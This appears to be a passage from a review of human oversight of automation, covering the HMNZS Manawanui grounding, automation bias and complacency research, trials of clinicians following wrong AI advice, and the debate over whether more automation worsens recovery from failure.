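The Court found no evidence of a power loss or a steering failure. It named three direct causes: the heading towards land, the crew's loss of awareness that the autopilot was on, and their mistaken belief that they had lost control of the thrusters, after which they did not follow the emergency cards for that fault. The first step on those cards was to switch from autopilot to manual control. If the crew had followed the procedure for the fault they wrongly thought they had, they would have corrected the real one. (Why a correct diagnosis depends on knowing the machine's logic is a subject for a later section.)

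The crew could not get the ship off the reef, and the captain ordered them to abandon it. Everyone got off safely. The ship caught fire, capsized and sank the next day.

In April 2025 the navy published the Court's final report, which added twelve contributing factors. Several concerned training. Neither the captain nor the supervisor held the qualification the navy required for that ship, and the supervisor had not finished the thruster courses. The officer of the watch held a qualification, but the Court decided he had not been eligible for it because he too had missed some of the courses. Other factors explain why the ship was so close to danger. Nobody had loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the electronic chart system, the surveyor in charge was doing that job for the first time, and the navy had never formally cleared the ship for survey work. The Court ruled out fatigue as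 a cause of the grounding.

Better training might have prompted someone to check the autopilot sooner, but it is less clear that ignorance caused the original error. The crew had switched the autopilot off for a turn only minutes earlier, so they presumably knew that they had to do so before turning. They may have forgotten that it was on again, as a driver can forget that her cruise control is on.

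In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the Chief of Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, said the navy's ships have so little in common that sailors must adapt to new procedures whenever they change ships. The officer of the watch had joined *Manawanui* in the May before the grounding.

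## Why do people miss a machine's failures or follow its wrong advice?

The crew of HMNZS *Manawanui* thought their thrusters had failed when the thrusters were working. Operators also make the opposite error of carrying on as if a failed machine were working.

Researchers divide these errors into two kinds. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, the operator follows the machine's wrong advice despite other evidence against it. Suppose a prescribing program checks for dangerous drug combinations and recommends doses. If the program misses a dangerous combination and a doctor prescribes it without checking for herself, she makes an omission error. If the program recommends a full dose and she orders it even though the patient's chart shows failing kidneys, she makes a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias, the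 tendency to rely on the automation's output instead of checking for oneself.

### The first experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began studying automation bias in the 1990s. People overlook things even without a machine, so Mosier and Skitka had to show that the aid itself caused errors. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from this research, compared participants who had an automated aid with others who faced the same events in the same tasks without one. The comparison showed that omission errors came from having the aid, not from general carelessness. But the aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly.

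Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested airline pilots in simulated flights. Every pilot who received a false automated alert about an engine shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine to idle. Pilots also tended to "remember" signs supporting the alert that had never appeared. An operator's account of what they checked is therefore weak evidence, including in accident inquiries.

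### When little happens

People miss some failures because their attention fades when there is little to see. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events vigilance. Experiments that Bainbridge cited found that it declines, and later studies found the same in people who watch for intrusions into computer networks, supervise partly automated trains or monitor industrial plants.

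Fading attention cannot be the whole explanation, though. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do other tasks by hand while automation monitored a simulated system. The automation occasionally failed, and participants had to notice. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

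Participants seem to have missed failures because they moved their attention from a machine that looked reliable to work that clearly needed it. Parasuraman and his colleagues called this complacency, which means checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Boredom doesn't explain these misses well, since the people with nothing else to do didn't do worst. But the result doesn't rule out boredom as a cause on long night shifts, when weeks may pass between failures.

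Experienced professionals also miss a machine's failures. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device missed a conflict near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers spotted it than when they worked without the device.

Driving is the largest natural test of this, since millions of people now use cars that steer and control their own speed but require the driver to watch the road at all times. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared this kind of partial automation with manual driving. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things. The difference was about half a standard deviation,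 conventionally a medium-sized effect. Glances away from both the road and the car's displays also increased, so drivers checking the displays does not explain the whole difference.

The evidence on what drivers do with their hands is weaker. Drivers took up more side tasks, such as texting, but the increase came from three groups tested in simulators. On real roads there was no significant difference, and the results as a whole showed signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. (The results on glances showed no such signs.)

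Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away because they are bored and want something to do. Their results only partly support this, since they found no overall difference in mental workload between the two kinds of driving. The average also doesn't show how dangerous the extra glances were. US government guidelines on in-car devices limit glances away from the road to 2 seconds each and 12 seconds for a whole task, and a driver can look away more often without exceeding either limit.

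### Why good machines get less checking

If an aid gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases, a doctor who uses it 50 times a day will see a wrong answer about once every 20 working days. If she checks every answer for a month, she has a better than one in three chance of finding nothing wrong, and she may reasonably wonder why she is still checking. But over a year of 230 working days, the aid will give her 11 or 12 wrong answers, and if she has come to check only half of its answers, she will miss at least five or six of the wrong ones. The same is true for someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day.

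The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin have studied how this habit forms. Their participants looked after a space capsule's simulated life-support system, which ran by itself until a valve or sensor failed. An aid then announced the fault and diagnosed it. Participants could confirm most diagnoses by opening two to four particular readings, each with a mouse click. After many correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

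*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier studies of this kind, in which 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed. Participants who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to skip readings. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers did, but people who use a very reliable machine seldom see it fail.

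### When the operator has the evidence and still follows the machine

Some participants in the Berlin experiments opened every reading they needed and still accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues concluded that incomplete checking is only one of three causes of commission errors. People may also notice that a reading contradicts the diagnosis but decide that the aid is more likely to be right, or they may look at the reading without taking it in.

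Doctors reading medical images with an AI aid seem to take these last two routes, because the evidence is already on the screen in front of them. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports how many mammograms the radiologists graded correctly:

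| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate how much harm bad suggestions do. They compare bad suggestions with good ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the fall comes from losing useful help. The experimenters also invented the suggestions, and made far more of them wrong than a hospital would tolerate.

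### Recent trials with AI advice

Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests with chatbots and other real AI systems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. This trial, too, had no group working without AI.

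Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, measured unaided performance. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students and the rest doctors, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told the participants the system had been 96 per cent accurate in testing. In fact it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, then half, and finally none.

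The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first ten cases to 58 per cent in the last ten. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and these first answers did not get worse as the AI failed. But the participants grew less confident in them, and their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

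However, participants rejected the AI's answer more often than they accepted it in the last ten cases, where the AI was always wrong and their accuracy was 58 per cent. The researchers also paired each of these recordings with a picture of a different heart sound, as a further clue that something was wrong, so the 58 per cent is hard to compare with the earlier figures.

The form of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with advice from GPT-4, without correcting its mistakes. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave the same one in 25 to 31 per cent of cases. When the wrong diagnosis came first in a list of five possibilities, they gave it in 63 to 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that a list looks complete and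 so discourages readers from considering other diagnoses. But GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format, so the difference may partly reflect how plausible the mistakes were.

Doctors can also follow wrong advice after reading the evidence correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate.

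Almost all of these trials test commission errors. Less is known about what clinicians do when an AI system leaves something out, although current systems may do so often. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung. GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8 per cent of scenarios when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Two newer models reported it in about half of the scenarios when asked for the same work-up. Shin did not test whether doctors would catch these omissions, but a doctor who assumes there is nothing else to find when the AI reports nothing else would miss them.

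### Evidence that doctors resist

Other studies found more scepticism. In a French experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed mammograms that either a colleague or a commercial AI system had already read. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading by the AI as one by a colleague. This may be partly because the AI's mistakes were easier to see. They rejected 63 per cent of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those over harmless lumps. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

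A trial in ordinary practice, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), compared the notes of doctors whose patients had first talked to a chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. The notes did not differ systematically, which suggests that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. This is weaker evidence about whether doctors follow wrong advice, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with the doctors.

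How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice appears to vary. Küper and colleagues found in 2025 that 223 dermatologists relied rather little on AI advice overall, but more when it was correct. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, which may explain much of the difference.

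### Is it a mistake to check less?

Checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible. A doctor who spends a minute confirming a correct answer has one less minute for other patients. A check is worth making if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the harm the error would do, and *c* is what is lost by making the check.

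If an aid errs once in 1,000 cases and a one-minute check reveals 80 per cent of its errors, catching one error takes an average of 1,250 minutes of checking, or about 21 hours. That much checking is worthwhile to catch a missed cancer, but not a misspelt word in a memo.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticised research on complacency, arguing that a missed failure doesn't prove an operator was complacent. An operator watching several displays will miss some failures even if he divides his attention in the best possible way. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often.

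The 1993 experiment does not meet this standard because it measured how many failures people detected, not how often they looked. The Berlin studies come closer, since the researchers knew which readings would confirm each diagnosis and recorded whether participants opened them. But checking everything is not always best, and these participants were also doing other tasks.

Following the advice can also be rational. Schlicker and colleagues told their participants that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, which is better than most of them could do alone. In the first ten cases, when the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, they would have scored higher by always agreeing with it. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups of radiologists. Judged by total errors, these doctors followed the AI too little when it was good and too much when it was bad.

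The argument that it is rational to check less is weakest when the machine's error rate can change without warning. People who check less because errors are rare also have fewer chances to notice when errors become common. Some checks are therefore worth making for what they reveal about the machine, even if the case being checked wouldn't justify them. A hospital can do this more easily than its doctors can, by regularly comparing a sample of the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses.

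### Do expertise, warnings or accountability help?

Expertise in the task usually helps people resist wrong advice. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did better than the others, though they still misjudged most of the wrongly labelled cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent, while the share for very experienced readers did not change. Each of those groups made only 30 such readings. In a study of radiographers, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong AI feedback also misled students more than qualified staff.

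Experience with the machine itself may make people more likely to miss its failures. Some of the driving studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed found that people used to partial automation did more side tasks with it on, or looked at those tasks for longer. One of Mosier's studies found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Experts can recognize wrong advice when they check the evidence, but expertise does not make them check it unprompted.

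Training seems to have the same limit. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. They also found that two-person crews made as many errors of each kind as people working alone, which is a problem for any system that relies on a second person to catch mistakes.

Warnings help to some extent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of cells, with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its bad advice less than students who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. But in a later experiment, people who had the AI and a general warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. The task was easy enough to do well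 without help, so the AI could provide little benefit to offset its errors.

A warning about a particular case gives the reader more information than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Pakistani trial's design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The study tested the two cues together, so the effect of each is unknown. The light is also a second automated aid, and doctors could come to rely on a green light as they did on the original advice.

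Having people answer before they see the AI's view, a popular remedy, did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Participants who did so scored 52 per cent in the last ten cases, while the others scored 65 per cent. Telling reviewers whether a colleague or the AI had done the first reading was more useful in the French mammogram study. They corrected 19 per cent of first-reader errors when they knew this and 14 per cent when they did not.

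Results are mixed on whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. In one laboratory experiment, Mosier and Skitka's group found that making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced it. With airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people already, and an airline cannot make its pilots feel accountable just by telling them they are responsible.

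## Does more automation make people worse at handling its failure?

Operators who notice a machine's failure still have to take over its work. Bainbridge expected this to be harder the more the machine had been doing. If she was right, each further step in automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. Laboratory experiments mostly support her prediction. It is much less clear whether it holds for trained professionals, and two groups of researchers have argued about this for years.

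### Choosing and watching

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave students a navigation task with five levels of help from an expert system, a program that works out recommendations from stored rules. At the first level, students worked alone. At the second, the program made suggestions. At the third, it acted if the student agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the student objected. At the fifth, it decided everything itself. Then the program failed, and the students had to make the decisions.

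Students who had worked with full automation took longer to make decisions after it failed than those who had worked by hand, and they had lower situation awareness. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who is no longer deciding or acting loses track of the process and so is slow to take back control.

Automation may make operators worse at handling its failure because they lose skill, stop paying attention, get less feedback from the system, or take in information passively when they have nothing to decide. Skill can hardly fade during one experiment. Inattention doesn't fit well either, because the students with full automation could report the basic facts of the situation about as well as the others, but they didn't understand what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was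 the most likely cause.

Their explanation is plausible, and it fits Bainbridge's view that operators form their picture of a process by making decisions about it. Someone who watches a program choose a route can look at the same information without comparing the options. This resembles the generation effect in memory research, in which people remember words better when they have to produce them than when they only read them.

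But this result has not replicated reliably, even in Endsley's own work. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), people had to control a changing situation. Their situation awareness tended to rise with the level of automation, and their performance after a failure hardly depended on that level.

### How researchers measure situation awareness

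Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, and much of the later dispute is about how to measure it. In Endsley's own method, they stop a simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask the operator questions, such as how high an aircraft is or where it will be in a minute. They can then check the answers against the simulator's records. But professionals dislike having a realistic exercise interrupted, and the interruption may change how they work.

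Other researchers leave the displays on and ask questions while the work continues. They reason that a good operator needs to know where to find a fact but doesn't have to remember it. Operators can also rate their own awareness afterwards, which is quick, but they may not know what they missed. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which drivers using automation overestimated their situation awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand.

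Researchers at the Halden project in Norway, an international nuclear safety research programme, tried tracking where control-room operators looked. The results correlated moderately (about 0.5) with scores from a question-based method, but scoring the eye movements by hand took too long. The researchers replaced eye tracking with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After a simulated event, operators rate how important various plant readings were to it, and researchers count how often the ratings agree with those of experts.

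Some studies infer poor awareness from errors. If an operator follows wrong advice, the researcher assumes that the operator did not understand the situation. This is convenient, but it is nearly circular if the researcher then attributes the errors to a loss of awareness.

### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published an analysis combining 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing what Wickens called the lumberjack effect (the higher the tree, the harder it falls), which predicts that as the machine does more of the work, routine performance improves but performance after a failure gets worse.

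The experiments used different tasks and measures, and few reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues kept only the order of the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau (τ), between the degree of automation and each result.

Suppose an experiment compares manual work with a low and a high degree of automation, and measures performance after a failure. That makes three pairs of conditions. In each pair, the condition with more automation did better, did worse or tied. Then

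τ = (*B* − *W*) / √(*N* × (*N* − *T*))

where *B* is the number of pairs in which more automation went with better performance, *W* the number in which it went with worse, *T* the number of ties, and *N* the total number of pairs.

| Performance after a failure | *B* | *W* | *T* | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets worse with each step up in automation | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Manual and low are equal, high is worse | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.82 |
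| Manual is best, low is worst, high is in between | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.33 |
| No significant differences | 0 | 0 | 3 | counted as 0 |

The averages across experiments came out in the expected direction:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Routine performance on other tasks | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
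| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures don't measure how large the effects were. τ would be −1 whether operators took one second or one minute longer to recover with more automation. An average of −0.34 means that more automation went with worse performance more often than with better performance, not that performance fell by 34 per cent.

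The method also treats every difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. Very small experiments often miss real effects, and when they do, they count as zeros with the same weight as large experiments. This probably made the averages weaker than they should be.

However, the evidence that more automation harms failure performance and situation awareness is weaker than the paper implies when it says it "fairly conclusively" confirmed the effect. Across the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was negative in five, at or near zero in three, and positive in one. The averages for failure performance and situation awareness were statistically significant at the usual threshold only on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in the predicted direction alone. Neither would have been significant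 on the more usual two-tailed test. The evidence that automation improves routine performance is much stronger.

Onnasch and her colleagues also separately analysed six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also chooses an action. The average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance (the individual values in their table average +0.74) and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They concluded that the risk rises sharply once the machine chooses the action, as one would expect from Endsley and Kiris's explanation.

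The −0.90 correlation rests on only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. The correlations in those two were −0.82 and −1, and both experiments came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. So the boundary between analysing and choosing is a reasonable hypothesis that two experiments support.

The analysis undermined the popular advice that designers should aim for a medium degree of automation. Onnasch and her colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. They suggested that, where manual recovery matters, operators should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions.

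### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four separately and found little sign of the pattern. With more automation, military personnel doing a task outside their expertise did worse in routine work, while airline pilots did better. The degree of automation made no significant difference in another military experiment and had no effect on any measure for air traffic controllers.

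The analysis had hardly any evidence on whether more automation makes professionals worse at handling its failure. Only the experiment with controllers, by Metzger and Parasuraman, contributed a result for performance after a failure. Fewer controllers spotted a conflict that their device had missed, but with 20 controllers the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven). Onnasch and her colleagues therefore entered it as a zero. They also cited the study of airline pilots as an example of the trade-off, although their table includes only its result for routine performance.

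*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Eight crews of three licensed operators used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through a procedure and can carry out some of the steps. Each crew worked through four versions of a scenario, one at each of four degrees of automation, from manual upwards.

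Each version of the scenario had three phases:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue. The remedy was to close a separate block valve.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak or an electrical fault, brought the pressure relief system into action. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
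3. The reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused trouble again.

Crews were no slower or worse at handling the failure when the degree of automation was higher, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness scores, measured by IPAQ, went up, and the trend accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in those scores.

Earlier nuclear studies had given similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes one at a simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect situation awareness, workload or performance after failures. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant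 from a cold start to half power while crews supported it. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After plant experts had examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), raised five objections to the nuclear study. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected them the same year in *The Harder They Fall*. In 2024 Endsley took up four of the five and added some of her own, which drew another reply.

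The fault was in a plant valve, and the procedure system itself never broke down or gave wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues point out that a working aid may well help a crew manage a faulty valve, so more automation would not be expected to do harm. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), answer that this idea of failure is too narrow to fit real aviation accidents, and Endsley agrees on this point. The stuck valve did halt the automated procedure, and operators would reasonably call that a failure. But it is a mild one, because a procedure that stops gives the crew a reason to look for the cause, whereas one that carries on with a wrong step does not.

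The experimenters did not measure how well crews performed when nothing was wrong, so the study could test only half of the trade-off. That would be enough if we knew that the higher degrees of automation helped in routine work. If they did not help much, crews had little reason to depend on them, and losing them would do little harm.

With only eight crews, the original analysis could easily have missed a real difference. This criticism was fair, and Skraaning and Jamieson accept that the analysis may have had somewhat weak statistical power. They had already added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which raised the power to 0.94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). Endsley's critique does not address this reanalysis.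 The reanalysis makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely, though it could have missed a smaller one.

Wickens and colleagues think that IPAQ, the questionnaire used to measure situation awareness, partly measures general knowledge of the plant, because it covers whether operators know that a valve is important but not whether they know if it is open. Endsley adds that crews filled it in at the end, when they might have worked out what had happened. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the stuck valve was a problem throughout the scenario, that experts keep a running memory of such things, and that no measure of situation awareness has been properly validated for this kind of work. They also object that Onnasch's analysis included much looser measures.

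The last complaint is justified, because a measure taken at the end cannot show what the crew understood when the valve first stuck, which is when a loss of awareness would have mattered. But it doesn't vindicate IPAQ. Endsley's argument from the overlap between the confidence intervals for the four degrees of automation is weaker, because each crew worked at all four, and those intervals include differences between crews that comparing each crew with itself removes.

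Every version of the scenario contained a stuck relief valve, so crews probably expected trouble after the first one. Skraaning and Jamieson respond that they randomised the order and that crews did not simply learn the answer, since some found the block valve early, some late and some never. But randomising the order only spreads the effects of practice evenly over the four degrees of automation. A fourth stuck valve is still less surprising than the first. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens said that performance should fall most at the first failure, so this lack of surprise is probably the study's most serious weakness as a test of his idea. Many of the laboratory experiments have the same weakness.

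Endsley accepts that more automation can sometimes raise situation awareness, because it frees people to take in more information. She thinks this advantage disappears when they have other tasks, and she thought the nuclear crews had none. Skraaning and Jamieson call her claim about the crews "grossly incorrect", since the crews had to monitor the whole plant while several problems built up at once. They know the simulator better than she does, and their description of the scenario supports their objection.

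As the degree of automation increased, the crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop and poorer cooperation with the automation. Both effects were clear. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that these ratings may reflect unfamiliar equipment, dislike of automation or a wish to please the experimenters. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who otherwise praised their work, thought experts' opinions deserved more weight, because experts may sense that they would struggle if something worse happened. The ratings are a reason to doubt that awareness improved, though they do not show that performance suffered.

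Endsley also reviewed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, compiled by Valerie Gawron, and classed 58 per cent as cases in which the crew were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This shows that professionals have the problem too, but the list has no comparison with less automated aircraft, so it doesn't show whether more automation makes the problem worse.

### Can real systems be ranked?

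All of this assumes that we can tell which of two systems is more automated. Researchers know this in an experiment because they build the systems, but it may be very hard to tell in a working plant.

Jamieson and Skraaning went back to a 1998 Halden experiment in which a team of experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. They tried to check the sorting by counting how many of the plant's automatic controllers, protections and programs were involved in each scenario, how often they acted and for how long. None of the resulting orders matched the experts', and almost any ranking was possible depending on how the activity was counted.

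A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that several airlines had similar trouble. They started with strict definitions of levels of automation for their pilots, but dropped these definitions after some experience because pilots can switch on an autopilot, automatic thrust and a flight computer in many combinations that do not fit a single ranking. The airlines' revised policies let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

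This makes the lumberjack effect harder to use as a design rule. It matters less for the narrower claim about who makes the decisions, since a designer can usually tell whether the operator or the machine will choose what to do next.

### What is left of the lumberjack effect

Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that people do not always handle failures worse when the machine has been doing more. They treat this as serious evidence against the lumberjack model because they read the model as a universal prediction. Endsley says it was only ever a claim about probabilities, which seems the more sensible reading. But designers can do little with a claim about probabilities unless they know how large the effect is and when to expect it, and nobody can yet tell them that for professional work.

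The nuclear study supports the view that trained crews with good procedures can cope about as well at a high degree of automation as at a low one when a plant fault stops their automation. It is not good evidence that more automation improves awareness, and it provides little evidence about a sudden first failure or about automation that gives wrong advice.

The laboratory finding that more automation makes people worse at handling its failure still holds as a tendency among people who have recently learned a task, but even among them it does not always appear. In an experiment at Wright State University in Ohio, both the degree of automation and its reliability affected performance, but failures did not reduce performance significantly more at higher degrees of automation.

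### Newer experiments

Laboratory experiments have become larger since the 18 that Onnasch and her colleagues collected. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, for example, assigned 102 students to each of two degrees of automation in simulated air traffic control. Nuclear simulator studies will never be able to recruit that many crews. It is still hard to tell whether large student experiments predict what professionals do.

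Another experiment in simulated air traffic control, published in 2025, avoided the problem of repeated failures by having the automation fail only once for each of its 192 participants. The lower degree of automation highlighted aircraft on course to come too close and left the participant to separate them. The higher degree separated them by itself. Some participants had one kind of automation, and some had both.

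| Automation provided | What failed | Compared with having only the higher degree, which failed |
|---|---|---|
| Both degrees | Only the higher degree | Participants noticed 23.6 seconds sooner, and 8 percentage points fewer missed the failure |
| Both degrees | Both | 15 percentage points more missed it |
| Only the lower degree | The lower degree | 42 percentage points more missed it |

Here people did worst, by a wide margin, when the lower degree of automation failed, although the lumberjack effect would suggest that they do worst when the higher degree fails. With the lower degree, they had still been separating the aircraft themselves, but they seem to have stopped searching for conflicts and waited for the highlighting to show them where to look. Many of them missed a conflict when the highlighting failed to mark it.

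That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that choosing actions is enough to keep a person informed. These participants chose every action, but only for the conflicts the machine had pointed out. Making the decisions may preserve an operator's understanding of problems she knows about, but it does little for problems she relies on the machine to find.

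## How does losing track of the situation block recovery?

The participants who waited for the highlighting to show them where to look never began to recover, because they did not know anything had gone wrong. Operators who notice a failure must still complete five steps, and each requires knowledge they need to have already.

| Step | What the operator needs to know | What a gap leads to |
|---|---|---|
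| Notice | What the machine should be doing now | Carrying on as if it were working |
| Find out the present state | Where to look, and which readings to trust | Acting on an outdated picture |
| Diagnose | How the machine and the process work | Treating the wrong fault |
| Choose | What each action does in this state | Doing what would be right in another situation |
| Act | How hard and how fast to act | Overcorrecting, which adds a second problem |
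| Check the effect | What should happen if the action works | Giving up a right action or persisting with a wrong one |

A gap in understanding at one step of recovery usually causes problems at the next. The bridge team of HMNZS *Manawanui* noticed at once that the ship was not turning, but they did not know that the autopilot was on, so they tried to fix the wrong fault.

People do not always take the steps in this order. Airline pilots, for example, learn to steady the aircraft before diagnosing the problem. They still need to know the aircraft's present state, because they can't level it without knowing that it is climbing.

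### Why the picture takes time to build

The plant operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift used that time to learn what the process had been doing. Suppose a tank is at 80 degrees. An operator who has been following the process may know that a colleague turned on the cooling ten minutes ago, and can therefore tell that the cooling isn't working. Someone who has just taken over knows only the temperature. Bainbridge warned that operators who take over in a hurry have to act on readings like this without knowing what led to them.

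The same gap makes it hard to check the effect of an action. If the plant responds oddly, an operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was clumsy. (A later section deals with how skill fades.)

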